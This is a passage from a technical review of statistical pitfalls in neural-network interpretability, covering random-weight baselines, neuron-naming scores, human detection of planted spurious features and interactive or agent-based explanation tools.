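*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem that is harder to fix. In one demonstration, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights. Several summaries of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A correction for multiple testing would remove these results. The problem is harder to fix when an effect is much too large to be luck but no larger than in a randomized network.

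The paper cites such cases for several methods, including the saliency maps that hardly changed after the network's parameters were reset. Dombrowski and colleagues also manipulated such maps without changing the network's predictions. Probes have recovered information with high accuracy from randomized embeddings. Sparse autoencoders have produced apparently interpretable units from language models with random weights.

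The paper proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, like an average calculated from a sample. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they would consider, and how they would measure errors. They would then report the uncertainty and test the explanation against explicit alternatives.

Sometimes several explanations fit equally well. If either of two units is enough to produce the output, switching them off one at a time doesn't change the output, just as removing the cooker didn't change the kitchen label. The paper uses a small example to show that activating each unit alone, like adding a cooker to an empty room, can reveal that the network uses both.

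To test an explanation against a network that has learned nothing, the paper suggests these steps:

1. Measure how well the explanation fits the trained network, for example by a probe's accuracy.
2. Randomize the weights, repeat the whole analysis and measure the fit again. Do this many times.
3. Calculate p as in a permutation test, counting the randomized networks with a fit at least as good.

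With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The researchers tried this on probes, with 100 randomized networks for each task. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized copies. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, so a sample of more than 1,000 sentences might have shown a significant difference. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomized copies.

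A third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes explained about 45% of the variation using only the word embeddings that enter Pythia-160m, a small language model. After those embeddings passed through layers with random weights, they still explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was clearly significant.

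### What an untrained network can rule out

A network with random weights still preserves information about its input. Two reviews that share many words will have similar embeddings, and a probe can learn that some of those words go with bad reviews. Comparing a trained network with a randomized one therefore separates what training added from what was already in the input.

The comparison can't show that the trained network ignores a feature. Suppose a network has learned to label an email "spam" if it contains the word "lottery". A probe might detect "lottery" just as easily in a randomized copy of the network, but the word still determines the trained network's label.

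In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes and on randomized copies. Another language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 units per autoencoder, then used it to judge which marked pieces of text activated the unit. In many settings, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and randomized networks. When the researchers gave each word a new random embedding every time it occurred, the scores fell nearly to chance. The randomized networks' units had probably been easy to explain because the same word always entered the network in the same form.

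The scores didn't reflect a difference between the networks. Units from the randomized networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every depth, while units from the trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports only small similarities between units from Pythia-70m and units from a randomized copy. Similar scores therefore don't imply that the network learned nothing from training.

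Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network performs a basic computation, such as preserving the structure of its input, and that a sparse autoencoder might describe this faithfully. If so, the explanation is true but reveals little about training. They also cite a study of chess games, where sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. One possible reason is that individual concepts are rare in text, which makes them easy to separate even before training, whereas useful chess concepts may not be rare.

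In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed parts of it at or near random values and trained the rest on activations from real language models. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. This is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it seems, because the partly random versions could still learn a great deal. In one of them, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point.

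Their other experiment is more worrying because they knew which directions the autoencoders should find. They built artificial activations from 3,200 directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth type found 43%.

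Controls other than randomizing the weights test different things. *ConceptTracer* (2026) describes a tool that shuffles concept labels to test whether they are independent of a network's activations. A randomized network could also show a significant association, since its activations still depend on the input. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two controls for directions inside a network. Shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure alone would produce the effect, and random directions that match the typical spread of the activations test whether any ordinary direction would.

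A control can also be too strict. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), random directions of the second kind were nearly parallel in one language model. The 95th percentile of their cosine similarity was 0.995, so a real finding could hardly have stood out. The user should therefore check the range of results a control produces before relying on a comparison with it.

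In the constructed case, the user could repeat the neighbour search in a randomized copy of the network. If about 12 of the 20 nearest neighbours still showed rulers, the original count would be poor evidence that training made the network group them. If only about four did, training probably made the network group rulers, or something that accompanies them. Neither result would show whether rulers are decisive.

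An untrained network is also a poor control for the intervention test. Removing a ruler changes many pixels, which may shift an untrained network's score. The ruler would then have a real effect on that network, so the result wouldn't be a false alarm. A trained network known to ignore rulers would be a better control.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the field's improvements so far, including random baselines, have been statistical, in response to the objection that the field needs better methods rather than more statistics. It exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, so by its standard the user can browse examples freely but needs controls before claiming to have explained the network.

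### Scores that reward the wrong name

A score for a unit's name can be misleading even when the network is trained and the labels are correct. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a unit that responds to pets. It activates for three pictures, of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not for pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They define recall and precision as follows:

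recall = active inputs that fit the name / all active inputs

precision = active inputs that fit the name / all inputs that fit the name

F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Name | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 1 |
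| Animal | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 0.67 |

Recall alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal". Someone who looks only at the highest-activating examples never sees the bear or the monkey, so they are measuring recall, and names that are too broad score well. Names that are too narrow can also score well. If the unit responds more strongly to dogs than to cats, the top examples may all be dogs, and "dog" will fit every one of them.

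Precision alone can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Dalal and colleagues searched for images under a neuron's name and counted how many activated the neuron, which is close to measuring precision and so favours narrow names.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two errors into tests of the scores themselves. They started with the best name for a unit and a correct list of the inputs that fit it. The missing-labels test removes half of the inputs from the list at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the list by adding random inputs, which imitates a name that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. They tried 18 measures on units from image and language models, and the table shows how often some of them fell:

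| Measure | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation, random inputs | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation, half of the inputs chosen for high activation | 88% | 60% |

Only five measures passed both tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity and two others that also balance the two kinds of error. Most failures involved units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit activates for 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a name fits those 10 plus 10 others. Accuracy is still 99.9%, because the name correctly excludes nearly all the inputs that don't activate the unit, but F1 is only 0.67.

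The effect size from the Mann-Whitney test has a similar weakness. If a name fits only 5 of the 10 active inputs, the probability that a random input that fits the name activates the unit more than a random input that doesn't is still above 0.999. A user who reports this effect size for a rare feature should also report F1.

Passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on units with known meanings, such as the final-layer unit for each class, by checking whether correct names scored higher than incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation did best, at 0.88, and recall scored 0.67. Precision had failed the missing-labels test but still scored 0.80, almost the same as F1's 0.81. Units in the middle of a network may behave differently, since nobody trained them to match a named class.

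### Can people find a planted feature?

A user can overlook a feature even when its score is sound. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting features in networks. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a network could learn to use the addition as a shortcut. The images were hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

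They then checked that each network used the planted feature. They took images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to another class, added the feature, and counted how many moved to the planted class. They classified a network as relying on the feature if more than 85% moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every feature and class.

In a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants knew that the network might rely on planted features. The median ratings for networks that did rely on them were:

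| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those who were warned and saw TCAV scores tended to reject the network. A lower rating doesn't show that someone found the planted feature, because unwarned participants who saw influential training images gave normal networks a median rating of 3 too.

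The heat maps also raised false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues added the hospital tag to an image, the heat maps often highlighted it even for networks that did not use it. TCAV was less prone to this error. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, less pessimistically, that some explanations may help detect planted features that nobody suspected. But it proposes a way to evaluate the explanations and does not show that people would notice the features.

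In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) gave people an easier task by listing the possible features. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal that differ in leg position, and made colour and block shape partly predictive of the kind. Participants judged whether each of five features was relevant to the network. Leg position, colour and block shape were relevant, while background and posture were not.

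Each participant saw one of three displays. The simplest was a grid of pictures sorted by the network's score, which is close to browsing examples. The others were edited pictures that gradually changed the score, and pictures with highlighted regions for concepts that an algorithm had found. Averaging the results for the 192 valid participants gives a hit rate, the share of relevant features that they called relevant, and a false-alarm rate, the share of irrelevant features that they called relevant:

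| Display | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures sorted by score | 79% | 17% |
| Edited pictures | 91% | 25% |
| Highlighted concepts | 37% | 75% |

Of the people who saw the edited pictures, 82% identified the colour bias, compared with 59% of those who saw the sorted grid. But the edits also changed the background slightly, and some participants concluded that the background mattered. Others missed the colour bias because they expected a relevant feature to hold in every picture, so they ruled out colour when they saw blue animals of both kinds. In *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier study with 30 people, fewer than half noticed either of two planted biases in a similar grid, though most correctly rejected the irrelevant features.

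Even when the answer is known, whether a feature counts as relevant depends on the null hypothesis. Sixt and colleagues changed one feature at a time and measured the network's response. Changing the block shape flipped 3.9% of labels, and bending the animal's body, part of the supposedly irrelevant posture, flipped 3.6%. Shape pushed the score in a fairly consistent direction, but bending did not. A participant who called posture relevant was therefore wrong if "relevant" means having a consistent effect, but right if it means being able to change the output.

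### A check for the ruler procedure

In the constructed case, a colleague could test the user's whole procedure with 20 pairs of networks, each pair with its own planted feature, such as a green sticker or a mark in the corner. The colleague adds the feature mostly to photographs of malignant lesions in one network's training data and to random photographs in the other's, so that it helps predict malignancy only in the first. They then add the feature to new photographs and remove it again to confirm that only the first network depends on it.

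The user receives the 40 networks in random order without knowing what the colleague planted. For both networks in a pair, the planted feature should correlate with malignant lesions in the browsing photographs, because otherwise the check would leave out the confounding that made rulers look important. The user then browses, writes down hypotheses and tests them as usual.

Suppose the user declares the planted feature decisive in 14 of the 20 networks that rely on it and in 2 of the 20 that don't. The hit rate is then 70% (95% interval 48% to 85%), and the false-alarm rate is 10% (95% interval 3% to 30%). Other features the user names count as neither hits nor false alarms unless the colleague measures their effects too.

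Reporting the step at which each miss happened also helps. If the user never noticed the feature in five of the six missed cases, a better display might help, but a larger confirmation set would do little. Obvious and subtle features should have separate hit rates, because a user who notices bright stickers might still miss a slight blur.

The share of findings that are false also depends on the base rate, as with the neuron named "buffet". If 10 of 100 suspected features were decisive and the same rates applied, the user would find 7 of them and raise 9 false alarms, so more than half of the findings would be false.

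## Interactive tools that join browsing and testing

Several research groups have built interactive tools for looking inside neural networks. A better display may help users notice decisive features they would otherwise miss, and some of these tools also run statistical tests while the user browses. How well a tool guards against false explanations depends on what the user can enter, what the software computes and what it leaves out.

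### What practitioners asked for

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) designed the tool *ACTIVIS* with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook. Some liked to follow single examples through a model, often from their own "test cases" with known labels. Others preferred to compare groups of examples, such as articles on one topic, because a single example with thousands of numerical features is hard to interpret.

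ActiVis supports both browsing and testing. The user sees a table with a column for each neuron and a row for each example or group, where a darker dot means stronger activation. A map beside the table places examples with similar activations close together. To explore a hunch, the user defines a group, such as all texts that contain a certain word, and the software adds a row with the group's average activations.

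In the paper's scenario, a network sorts questions by the kind of answer they require. The user notices that it often misclassifies questions about numbers as requests for a description, and that many of these begin with "What is", such as "What is the diameter of a golf ball?". She adds a row for all questions that begin this way, sees no clear pattern in it, and suspects that the network hasn't learned to tell different kinds of "What is" questions apart. The hypothesis is reasonable, but ActiVis has no way to test it. She would need to compare error rates for "What is" questions and other questions, using questions she hadn't browsed.

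Averages also hide how much the examples in a group vary. If a user defines 100 groups and looks at a layer with 100 neurons, the table contains 10,000 averages, and some will stand out by chance, especially in small groups. One engineer wanted the software to suggest interesting groups, which would add to the problem. *VizRec* (2018), a paper on software that recommends charts, explains that a correction then has to cover every test the software could have run, including those it didn't. With 2,000 candidate groups, the Bonferroni limit would be 0.05/2,000 = 0.000025.

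Kahng and colleagues also held 60-minute sessions with three employees, who used ActiVis on their own models. Two of them had test cases ready, such as "Let's take a cab", which a model should recognise as being about transport. Choosing examples before seeing the activations offers some protection against confirmation bias. The third employee noticed that some very different texts produced similar activations and that some neurons never activated, and decided to change the training settings. Kahng and colleagues didn't measure whether users reached correct conclusions in these sessions.

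*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for people who are not experts in AI. The software cuts photographs into pieces and groups the pieces that the network represents similarly. It treats each group as a concept and computes its TCAV score 20 times with different comparison images. It then uses a t-test to remove concepts whose scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. The user can browse a map of concepts, see which ones raise or lower the score for a class, and attach notes to clusters of similar concepts.

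Huang and colleagues extracted 1,211 concepts from 143 classes and mention no correction for multiple testing. They give the threshold as "p > 0.01", presumably a typo for p < 0.01. At the default of ten concepts per class, there would be 1,430 tests, and about 14 would pass by chance if no concept mattered. Because 14 is small compared with 1,211, the baseline of 0.5 is probably a bigger weakness than the missing correction. The TCAV score of a meaningless direction can also differ from 0.5.

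Ten people tried the tool, nine of them graduate students in computer science. Several checked their guesses by looking at similar concepts. One explained, "I want to know if my thought is correct". Checking a guess this way is positive testing, which has the same weakness here as in Wason's number task. Concepts that resemble the original will mostly fit the guess even if the guess is too narrow.

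A couple of participants found that some photographs labelled "tiger cat" showed tigers. Browsing alone was enough to find these errors, because anyone can check a label by looking at the photograph. Participants couldn't use the tool to explain some other observations. For example, one wondered why the letters spelling "police" counted against the label "police van". Two participants asked to compare concepts side by side, and one of three experts interviewed separately wanted the tool to show what distinguishes one class from another. Participants rated the tool easy to use, but the study didn't check whether their explanations of the network were right.

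### Turning an arrow on a map

Janik and Sankaran's tool lets the user explore directions in a layer without first collecting pictures of a concept. It displays 25,000 photographs as dots on a flat map, and the user can turn an arrow that represents a concept direction. Dots from the chosen class turn blue if a small step along the arrow would raise the class score, and red if the step would lower it. The tool also displays photographs that lie in the arrow's direction. For the class "flagpole", an arrow that turned the dots blue pointed towards masts and bridge supports, so a user might guess that the network responds to tall, thin uprights.

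The layer produces 190,608 numbers for each photograph, and the flat map shows at most about 4% of their variation, because its main axis captures only about 2% and the other axis can't capture more than that. Photographs that are close together on the map could therefore be far apart in the layer. The tool also doesn't count the directions tried, although every turn of the arrow is another comparison.

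### Screening 500 directions

Janik and Sankaran also tried letting software search for directions, using a simulation simple enough to check by eye. They scattered 2,000 points over a square and divided them into three classes: a small circle in the middle, the area above the midline and the area below it. They trained a network with 20 hidden units to classify the points, then drew 500 random directions in the space of those units. For each direction, they calculated how a small step would change a class score at each of the 2,000 points. The test statistic was the standard deviation of these changes, so a direction scored higher the more its effect varied from point to point.

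At an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, about 25 of 500 uninteresting directions would pass. Janik and Sankaran considered the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but each candidate would have needed its own set of random comparison directions, which takes a lot of computation. They used the local false discovery rate instead. For a direction with statistic z, it is

local FDR(z) = π₀ f₀(z) / f(z),

where π₀ is the share of all directions that are uninteresting, f₀ describes how the statistic is distributed among uninteresting directions, and f describes how it is distributed among all of them.

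Suppose the software estimates that 19 uninteresting directions will have a statistic between 1.8 and 2.0, and it finds 20 directions in that range. The local rate is 19/20 = 0.95, so any one of them is probably uninteresting. Between 3.0 and 3.2, it estimates 0.5 uninteresting directions and finds 10 directions in total, so the local rate is 0.5/10 = 0.05.

An overall false discovery rate can hide a weak finding among strong ones. If nine selected directions each have a 1% chance of being false and a tenth has a 41% chance, the average is 5%. A user who cares about the tenth direction needs its local false discovery rate, 41%. Selecting only directions with a local rate of at most 5% also keeps the overall rate at or below 5%, if the estimates are right.

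The method is weakest in its estimates of π₀ and f₀, which nobody knows in advance. It assumes that most directions are uninteresting and fits a curve to the bulk of the statistics, so "interesting" means that a direction stands out from the others. If most directions had a large effect, the method would treat a large effect as normal. Because it uses the standard deviation, it would also miss a direction that raised the score by the same amount at every point, since the standard deviation would be zero.

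In the simulation, the directions found for the upper and lower classes were mostly vertical, and those for the circle pointed in many directions, as the classes' shapes would suggest. This is encouraging, but Janik and Sankaran judged the match by eye and didn't report an error rate. Random search would also work poorly in a large layer. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and the one a user hopes to find is typically about 1/√d. This is 0.22 for 20 units but 0.002 for the 190,608 numbers behind the map, so 500 random directions would almost certainly all miss. Janik and Sankaran acknowledge that more efficient ways to choose candidates probably exist.

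Janik and Sankaran describe the screen as exploratory. Someone still has to look at examples of a selected direction, propose a name for it, and test that name on held-out data.

### Testing every neuron against every concept

The user of *ConceptTracer* starts with names. They supply a list of concepts and a yes-or-no label for every example, and the software tests each neuron against each concept. It computes two effect sizes. Saliency measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about a label, on a scale from 0 to 1. Selectivity is the share of the neuron's total saliency that belongs to one concept:

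selectivity = saliency for the concept / sum of saliencies for all concepts.

If a neuron has saliencies of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10 for three concepts, its selectivity for the first is 0.60. Adding a fourth concept with a saliency of 0.10 lowers this to 0.50, although the neuron is unchanged. Selectivities can therefore be compared only between analyses that use the same list of concepts.

The p-values come from a permutation test with a built-in correction:

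1. Shuffle the examples' labels, keeping each example's labels together so that concepts which often occur together still do.
2. Recompute the saliency of every pair of neuron and concept, and keep only the largest value.
3. Repeat this many times. The corrected p-value for a real pair is the share of shuffles whose largest value is at least as high as the pair's own saliency.

The software does the same for selectivity and combines the two p-values with a Bonferroni correction. Comparing each pair's value with the largest value from a whole shuffled analysis controls the chance of any false finding, however many pairs there are. The demonstration applied ConceptTracer to TabPFN, a network for tabular data, using records from a hospital emergency department. The 4,608 neurons and 660 diagnoses or groups of diagnoses formed about three million pairs, so an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 could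 have let through about 150,000 pairs by chance. With the correction, fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for a concept.

This is the most thorough correction in any of these tools, but some details could weaken it. A Bonferroni combination usually doubles the smaller of the two p-values. If ConceptTracer does this, a pair could pass because of its saliency alone. The software also shuffles hospital visits, but some patients had several, so it would be safer to keep each patient's visits together when shuffling. The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be, and the paper doesn't state it.

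By default, the user sees only significant pairs, with their saliency and selectivity. These effect sizes will tend to be too high, because a pair is more likely to pass a strict threshold when chance has inflated its score. Recomputing the selected pairs' scores on new records would correct this. The results also show only association. For example, some neurons in a network trained to predict transfer to intensive care responded to depression, but this doesn't show that the network uses depression to make its prediction.

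### Editing a face and watching the score

*Explainability Requires Interactivity* (Kirchler, Graf and colleagues, 2021) presents software that lets users test a guess about a classifier by editing a photograph of a face. The software recreates the photograph with an image generator, and the user mixes in properties of other faces, such as darker hair or more makeup. It shows the edited faces in order of the classifier's score, with the score printed above each one. Kirchler and colleagues describe this as a way to verify or falsify a hypothesis.

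Kirchler and colleagues tried it on a network that classifies faces as smiling or not. Heat maps mostly highlighted the mouth, as a person would expect. But for one face that the network had classified with low confidence, darker skin and hair led to a confident "not smiling", and moderate makeup led to a confident "smiling", though the expression hardly changed. In two other faces, closing an open mouth barely lowered the score. They suggest that the makeup effect came from the training photographs, because female celebrities at public events are more likely both to wear makeup and to smile.

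A single edited picture can refute a sweeping claim. For example, if a clean edit outside the mouth flips the label, the network doesn't respond only to the mouth. But one picture can't establish a general effect. Makeup lowered the score of another face, and darker skin made no difference to a face that the network already confidently classified as smiling.

The edit that darkened the skin and hair also enlarged the eyes slightly, and there was no sham edit for comparison. The user also chooses the faces and decides when to stop. If makeup were equally likely to raise or lower the score of any face, a user who expected a rise and tried five faces would have a 1 − 0.5⁵ = 97% chance of seeing at least one rise. Kirchler and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias may persist, but argue that interactive tools at least let users test their ideas.

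With a few changes, such a tool could support a proper intervention test. The software would pick faces at random from a confirmation set, and the user would prepare a makeup edit and a sham edit for each. The scores would stay hidden until the user had saved all the edits, so that the user couldn't keep adjusting a picture until its score moved in the expected direction. The same design would suit the skin-lesion photographs, but the generator might not work well on them. Kirchler and colleagues say that high-quality generators usually need at least several thousand training images and work best on standardised pictures.

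### Training a second network with a hint

*HypoML* (Wang, Alexander and colleagues, 2020) lets users test whether extra information about a concept would help a network. The user enters a hypothesis by adding this information to the images as a hint, then trains a plain network on images with random noise in place of the hint and an assisted network on images with the hint. Testing each network with and without the hint gives four sets of results. HypoML compares all six pairs of these sets with paired t-tests and uses fixed rules to decide which of 12 linked hypotheses the comparisons support. The user sees the 12 verdicts first and can trace each one back to the p-values and accuracies.

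In one example, the networks classify small pictures of clothing that Wang and colleagues had rotated at random. The hint is an upright copy of the same item beside the rotated one. Each network learned from 40,000 pictures and took the test on 6,666 others. Four of the six comparisons are enough to explain the verdicts:

| Comparison | Result | What HypoML concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted network with the hint, against plain network without it | Better | The hint is useful, and the assisted network has learned to use it |
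| Assisted network with the hint, against the same network without it | Better | The hint helps the assisted network |
| Assisted network without the hint, against plain network without it | Worse | Training with the hint made the assisted network worse at using the rotated picture alone |
| Plain network with the hint, against the same network without it | Worse | The hint harms a network that never learned to use it |

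The remaining comparisons are between the assisted network and the plain network with the hint. The hint had harmed the plain network, so the assisted network could outperform it even if it performed poorly. Under the rules, such a result supports no conclusion.

HypoML confirmed six of the 12 hypotheses. One of them is that the assisted network has learned the concept. The paper lists this as hypothesis 3, but by its own definitions it is hypothesis 4. The first comparison contradicts hypothesis 3, which is that the plain network had already learned the concept.

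Wang and colleagues mention no correction for multiple testing. With six tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false difference could reach 30%. The user can also change the p-value threshold after seeing the results, and the verdicts update immediately. This is convenient for exploring but makes it easy to pick the threshold that gives the desired verdict. The rules also add up supporting and contradicting comparisons as votes of equal weight, so "unproven" can mean either no evidence or conflicting evidence.

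Wang and colleagues trained only one network of each kind, a more serious problem that a correction wouldn't fix. Two networks trained on identical data can differ in accuracy because they started from different random settings. With thousands of test images, even a small difference can be statistically significant. For example, if exactly one of the two networks is right on 6% of the 6,666 images, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy gives p < 0.001. Training several networks of each kind would show whether the difference exceeds the usual variation between training runs.

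The third comparison in the table also has an alternative explanation. The assisted network had always received an upright picture in that part of the image, so the unfamiliar noise that replaced it in the test may itself have lowered accuracy. In another example, the hint showed each item at a realistic size. Wang and colleagues chose that size from a range for the item's correct class, so the size alone could reveal part of the answer.

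HypoML also differs from the constructed case in testing whether extra information helps a new network, rather than whether the original network relies on it. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions, so telling a new network about them might well improve its diagnoses even if the original network doesn't rely on them. The closest comparison to an intervention test is between the assisted network with the hint and the same network without it. When the hint was a square showing the item's average brightness, the assisted network did better with the hint than without it, but there was no clear evidence that the hint was useful overall. The assisted network had apparently come to rely on information that it may not have needed.

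### How the tools compare

The table lists Janik and Sankaran's map and screen separately because only the screen has a statistical safeguard.

| Tool | How a hypothesis enters | What the software computes | Correction for multiple tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActiVis | User defines a group of examples | Average activations | None | No statistical test |
| ConceptExplainer | User writes a note on a cluster | TCAV scores and t-tests | None mentioned | Users check guesses against similar concepts |
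| Concept map | User turns an arrow | Effect of a small step on the class score | None | Map shows at most about 4% of the variation |
| Screen of random directions | Software proposes directions | Standard deviation of the effects | Local false discovery rate | Directions have no names |
| ConceptTracer | User supplies labelled concepts | Saliency, selectivity and permutation p-values | Largest value per shuffle, then Bonferroni | Association only |
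| Face editor | User edits a picture | New score | None | No sham edit or error rate |
| HypoML | User adds a hint to the images | Six paired t-tests | None mentioned | One training run per network |

None of these tools reserves a sealed set for the user's hypotheses or keeps a log of what the user looked at.

### Rules for a better tool

A tool should record every comparison, because users forget the ones that led nowhere. Zhao and colleagues built such a log into AWARE, a system for exploring tables with charts. It records hypotheses automatically, using default rules about which charts count as tests. They based these rules on watching over 50 people explore data. In a small study they ran, every participant found apparent insights in census data within minutes, but almost nobody tested whether a difference could be due to chance.

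A study of 28 students by Zgraggen and colleagues supports part of this rule. Correcting for every comparison greatly reduced false discoveries, but an experimenter had to reconstruct the list of comparisons with each student. An automatic log would be less accurate, since software can't see what a person was comparing in their head. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) notes that this line of research implies that people exploring data are often doing rough confirmatory analysis. Because the default rules can count too many hypotheses, AWARE lets users delete a recorded one. It would be safer to keep deleted entries visible with a reason, though nobody seems to have tested this suggestion.

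The software should also keep the sealed set hidden from the user. *VizRec* calls testing on an independent sample the simplest and safest method, but notes that exploration needs as much data as possible. In the constructed case, the tool would put all of a patient's photographs in the same half, refuse to display the sealed ones, and run a test only after the user had entered the hypothesis and the smallest effect that matters. The study by Zgraggen and colleagues supports testing on fresh data, but the benefit of having software enforce this rests on reasoning alone.

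It is easy to add a step that asks users what they expect before showing them a result. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) reports that people make fewer false discoveries when asked to express their beliefs visually. The study concerns data visualization, so its findings may not fully apply to pictures that a network treats as alike.

Contrast examples should appear by default, such as lesions with a ruler beside similar ones without. Users have asked for comparisons, and some designers in Schoop and colleagues' study liked them. The evidence that contrasts improve accuracy is less direct. Borowski and colleagues' participants did better with contrasting examples than with a single photograph, but they also saw many more pictures. A fair test would keep the number of pictures the same and vary only whether some were contrasts.

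Finally, a tool should display effect sizes and confidence intervals beside p-values. In the constructed case, the interval for removing the ruler shows how large an effect the test could have missed, which p = 1 doesn't. The study by Sarma and colleagues supports displaying intervals, but it didn't test displaying effect sizes beside p-values, so that recommendation is based only on reasoning. Displaying all three measures also won't always expose confounding, since the confounded association between rulers and the network's label looked convincing on each of them.

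## Workflows in which a language model browses and proposes

With the interactive tools, a person still has to look at the examples and think of an explanation. A language model can now do both, and a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, can do so for photographs. The usual loop has four steps:

1. The model reads examples that strongly activate a unit or receive the same output, and proposes a feature that they share.
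2. It designs a test, such as a set of new pictures with and without the feature.
3. A program feeds the test inputs to the network and returns the results.
4. The model accepts the proposal, or revises it and goes back to step 2.

Researchers call a system that chooses its own next step in such a loop an agent.

### Checking a name with generated images

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automates the loop of proposing and testing hypotheses, but without revising them. It names neurons in the second-to-last layer of an image network.

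It first skips neurons that have no clear preference. For each neuron, it divides the 99th percentile of the activations across a dataset by the median, and continues only if the result is above 10. It then takes the 20 images that activate the neuron most, crops each one to the region responsible, and groups similar crops, so a neuron that responds to several things can receive several names.

The names come from a fixed list, such as 3,000 common words, so the method can't propose any others. CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and phrases in the same space, compares every crop in a group with every entry on the list. The two entries with the highest average cosine similarity to the crops become hypotheses.

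To check a name, an image generator draws pictures from it, and the method measures how many of them activate the neuron:

activation rate = generated images above the neuron's threshold / all generated images.

The threshold is the activation that only 1% of the original images exceed. For one neuron, the candidate names were "small round beards", with an activation rate of 26%, and "curly dense coat", with 98%. The method discards every name whose rate is below the average for all the names.

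On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the remaining names had a mean activation rate of 86%. The best earlier method, CLIP-Dissect, scored 58%, so Ji and colleagues describe their result as about 1.5 times as good. But the method uses the same generated images to choose which names to keep and to score them, which can inflate the result. If every name had a true rate of 65% and were tested on ten images, about half would score above 65% by luck, and those would have a mean rate of 77%. Without the verification step, the method scored 73%, which is a fairer comparison with 58%.

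In the last layer, where each neuron stands for a known class, the method hardly improved on CLIP-Dissect. Its proposed names had an average similarity of 0.791 to the correct names, compared with 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect with the same list.

The activation rate is close to precision, so a name that is too narrow can still score well. A significance test would not fix this, and it could also accept poor names. Even the 26% for "small round beards" is far above the 1% expected from ordinary images, so that name would pass with enough pictures. Comparing the pictures with generated pictures of similar things, such as straight coats, would be more informative.

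Generated pictures avoid the quirks of the original dataset, but they may look nothing like the network's usual inputs. For a network trained on satellite photographs, the activation rate fell to 75%, and the generated pictures differed visibly from real aerial views.

### Revising after a failed test

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that also revises its hypotheses. The agent looks for properties that raise or lower an image network's score for an object. It can view the 15 highest-scoring images from a large dataset, generate or edit images, and see how the network scores them.

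When the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. All 20 contain the object, but only the first ten have the suspected property. An image generator produces the pictures, and the network scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent studies the exceptions and starts another round. For example, it first concluded that a network detected teddy bears better in educational settings, but the highest scores went to pictures of children playing with the bears, so it revised the explanation.

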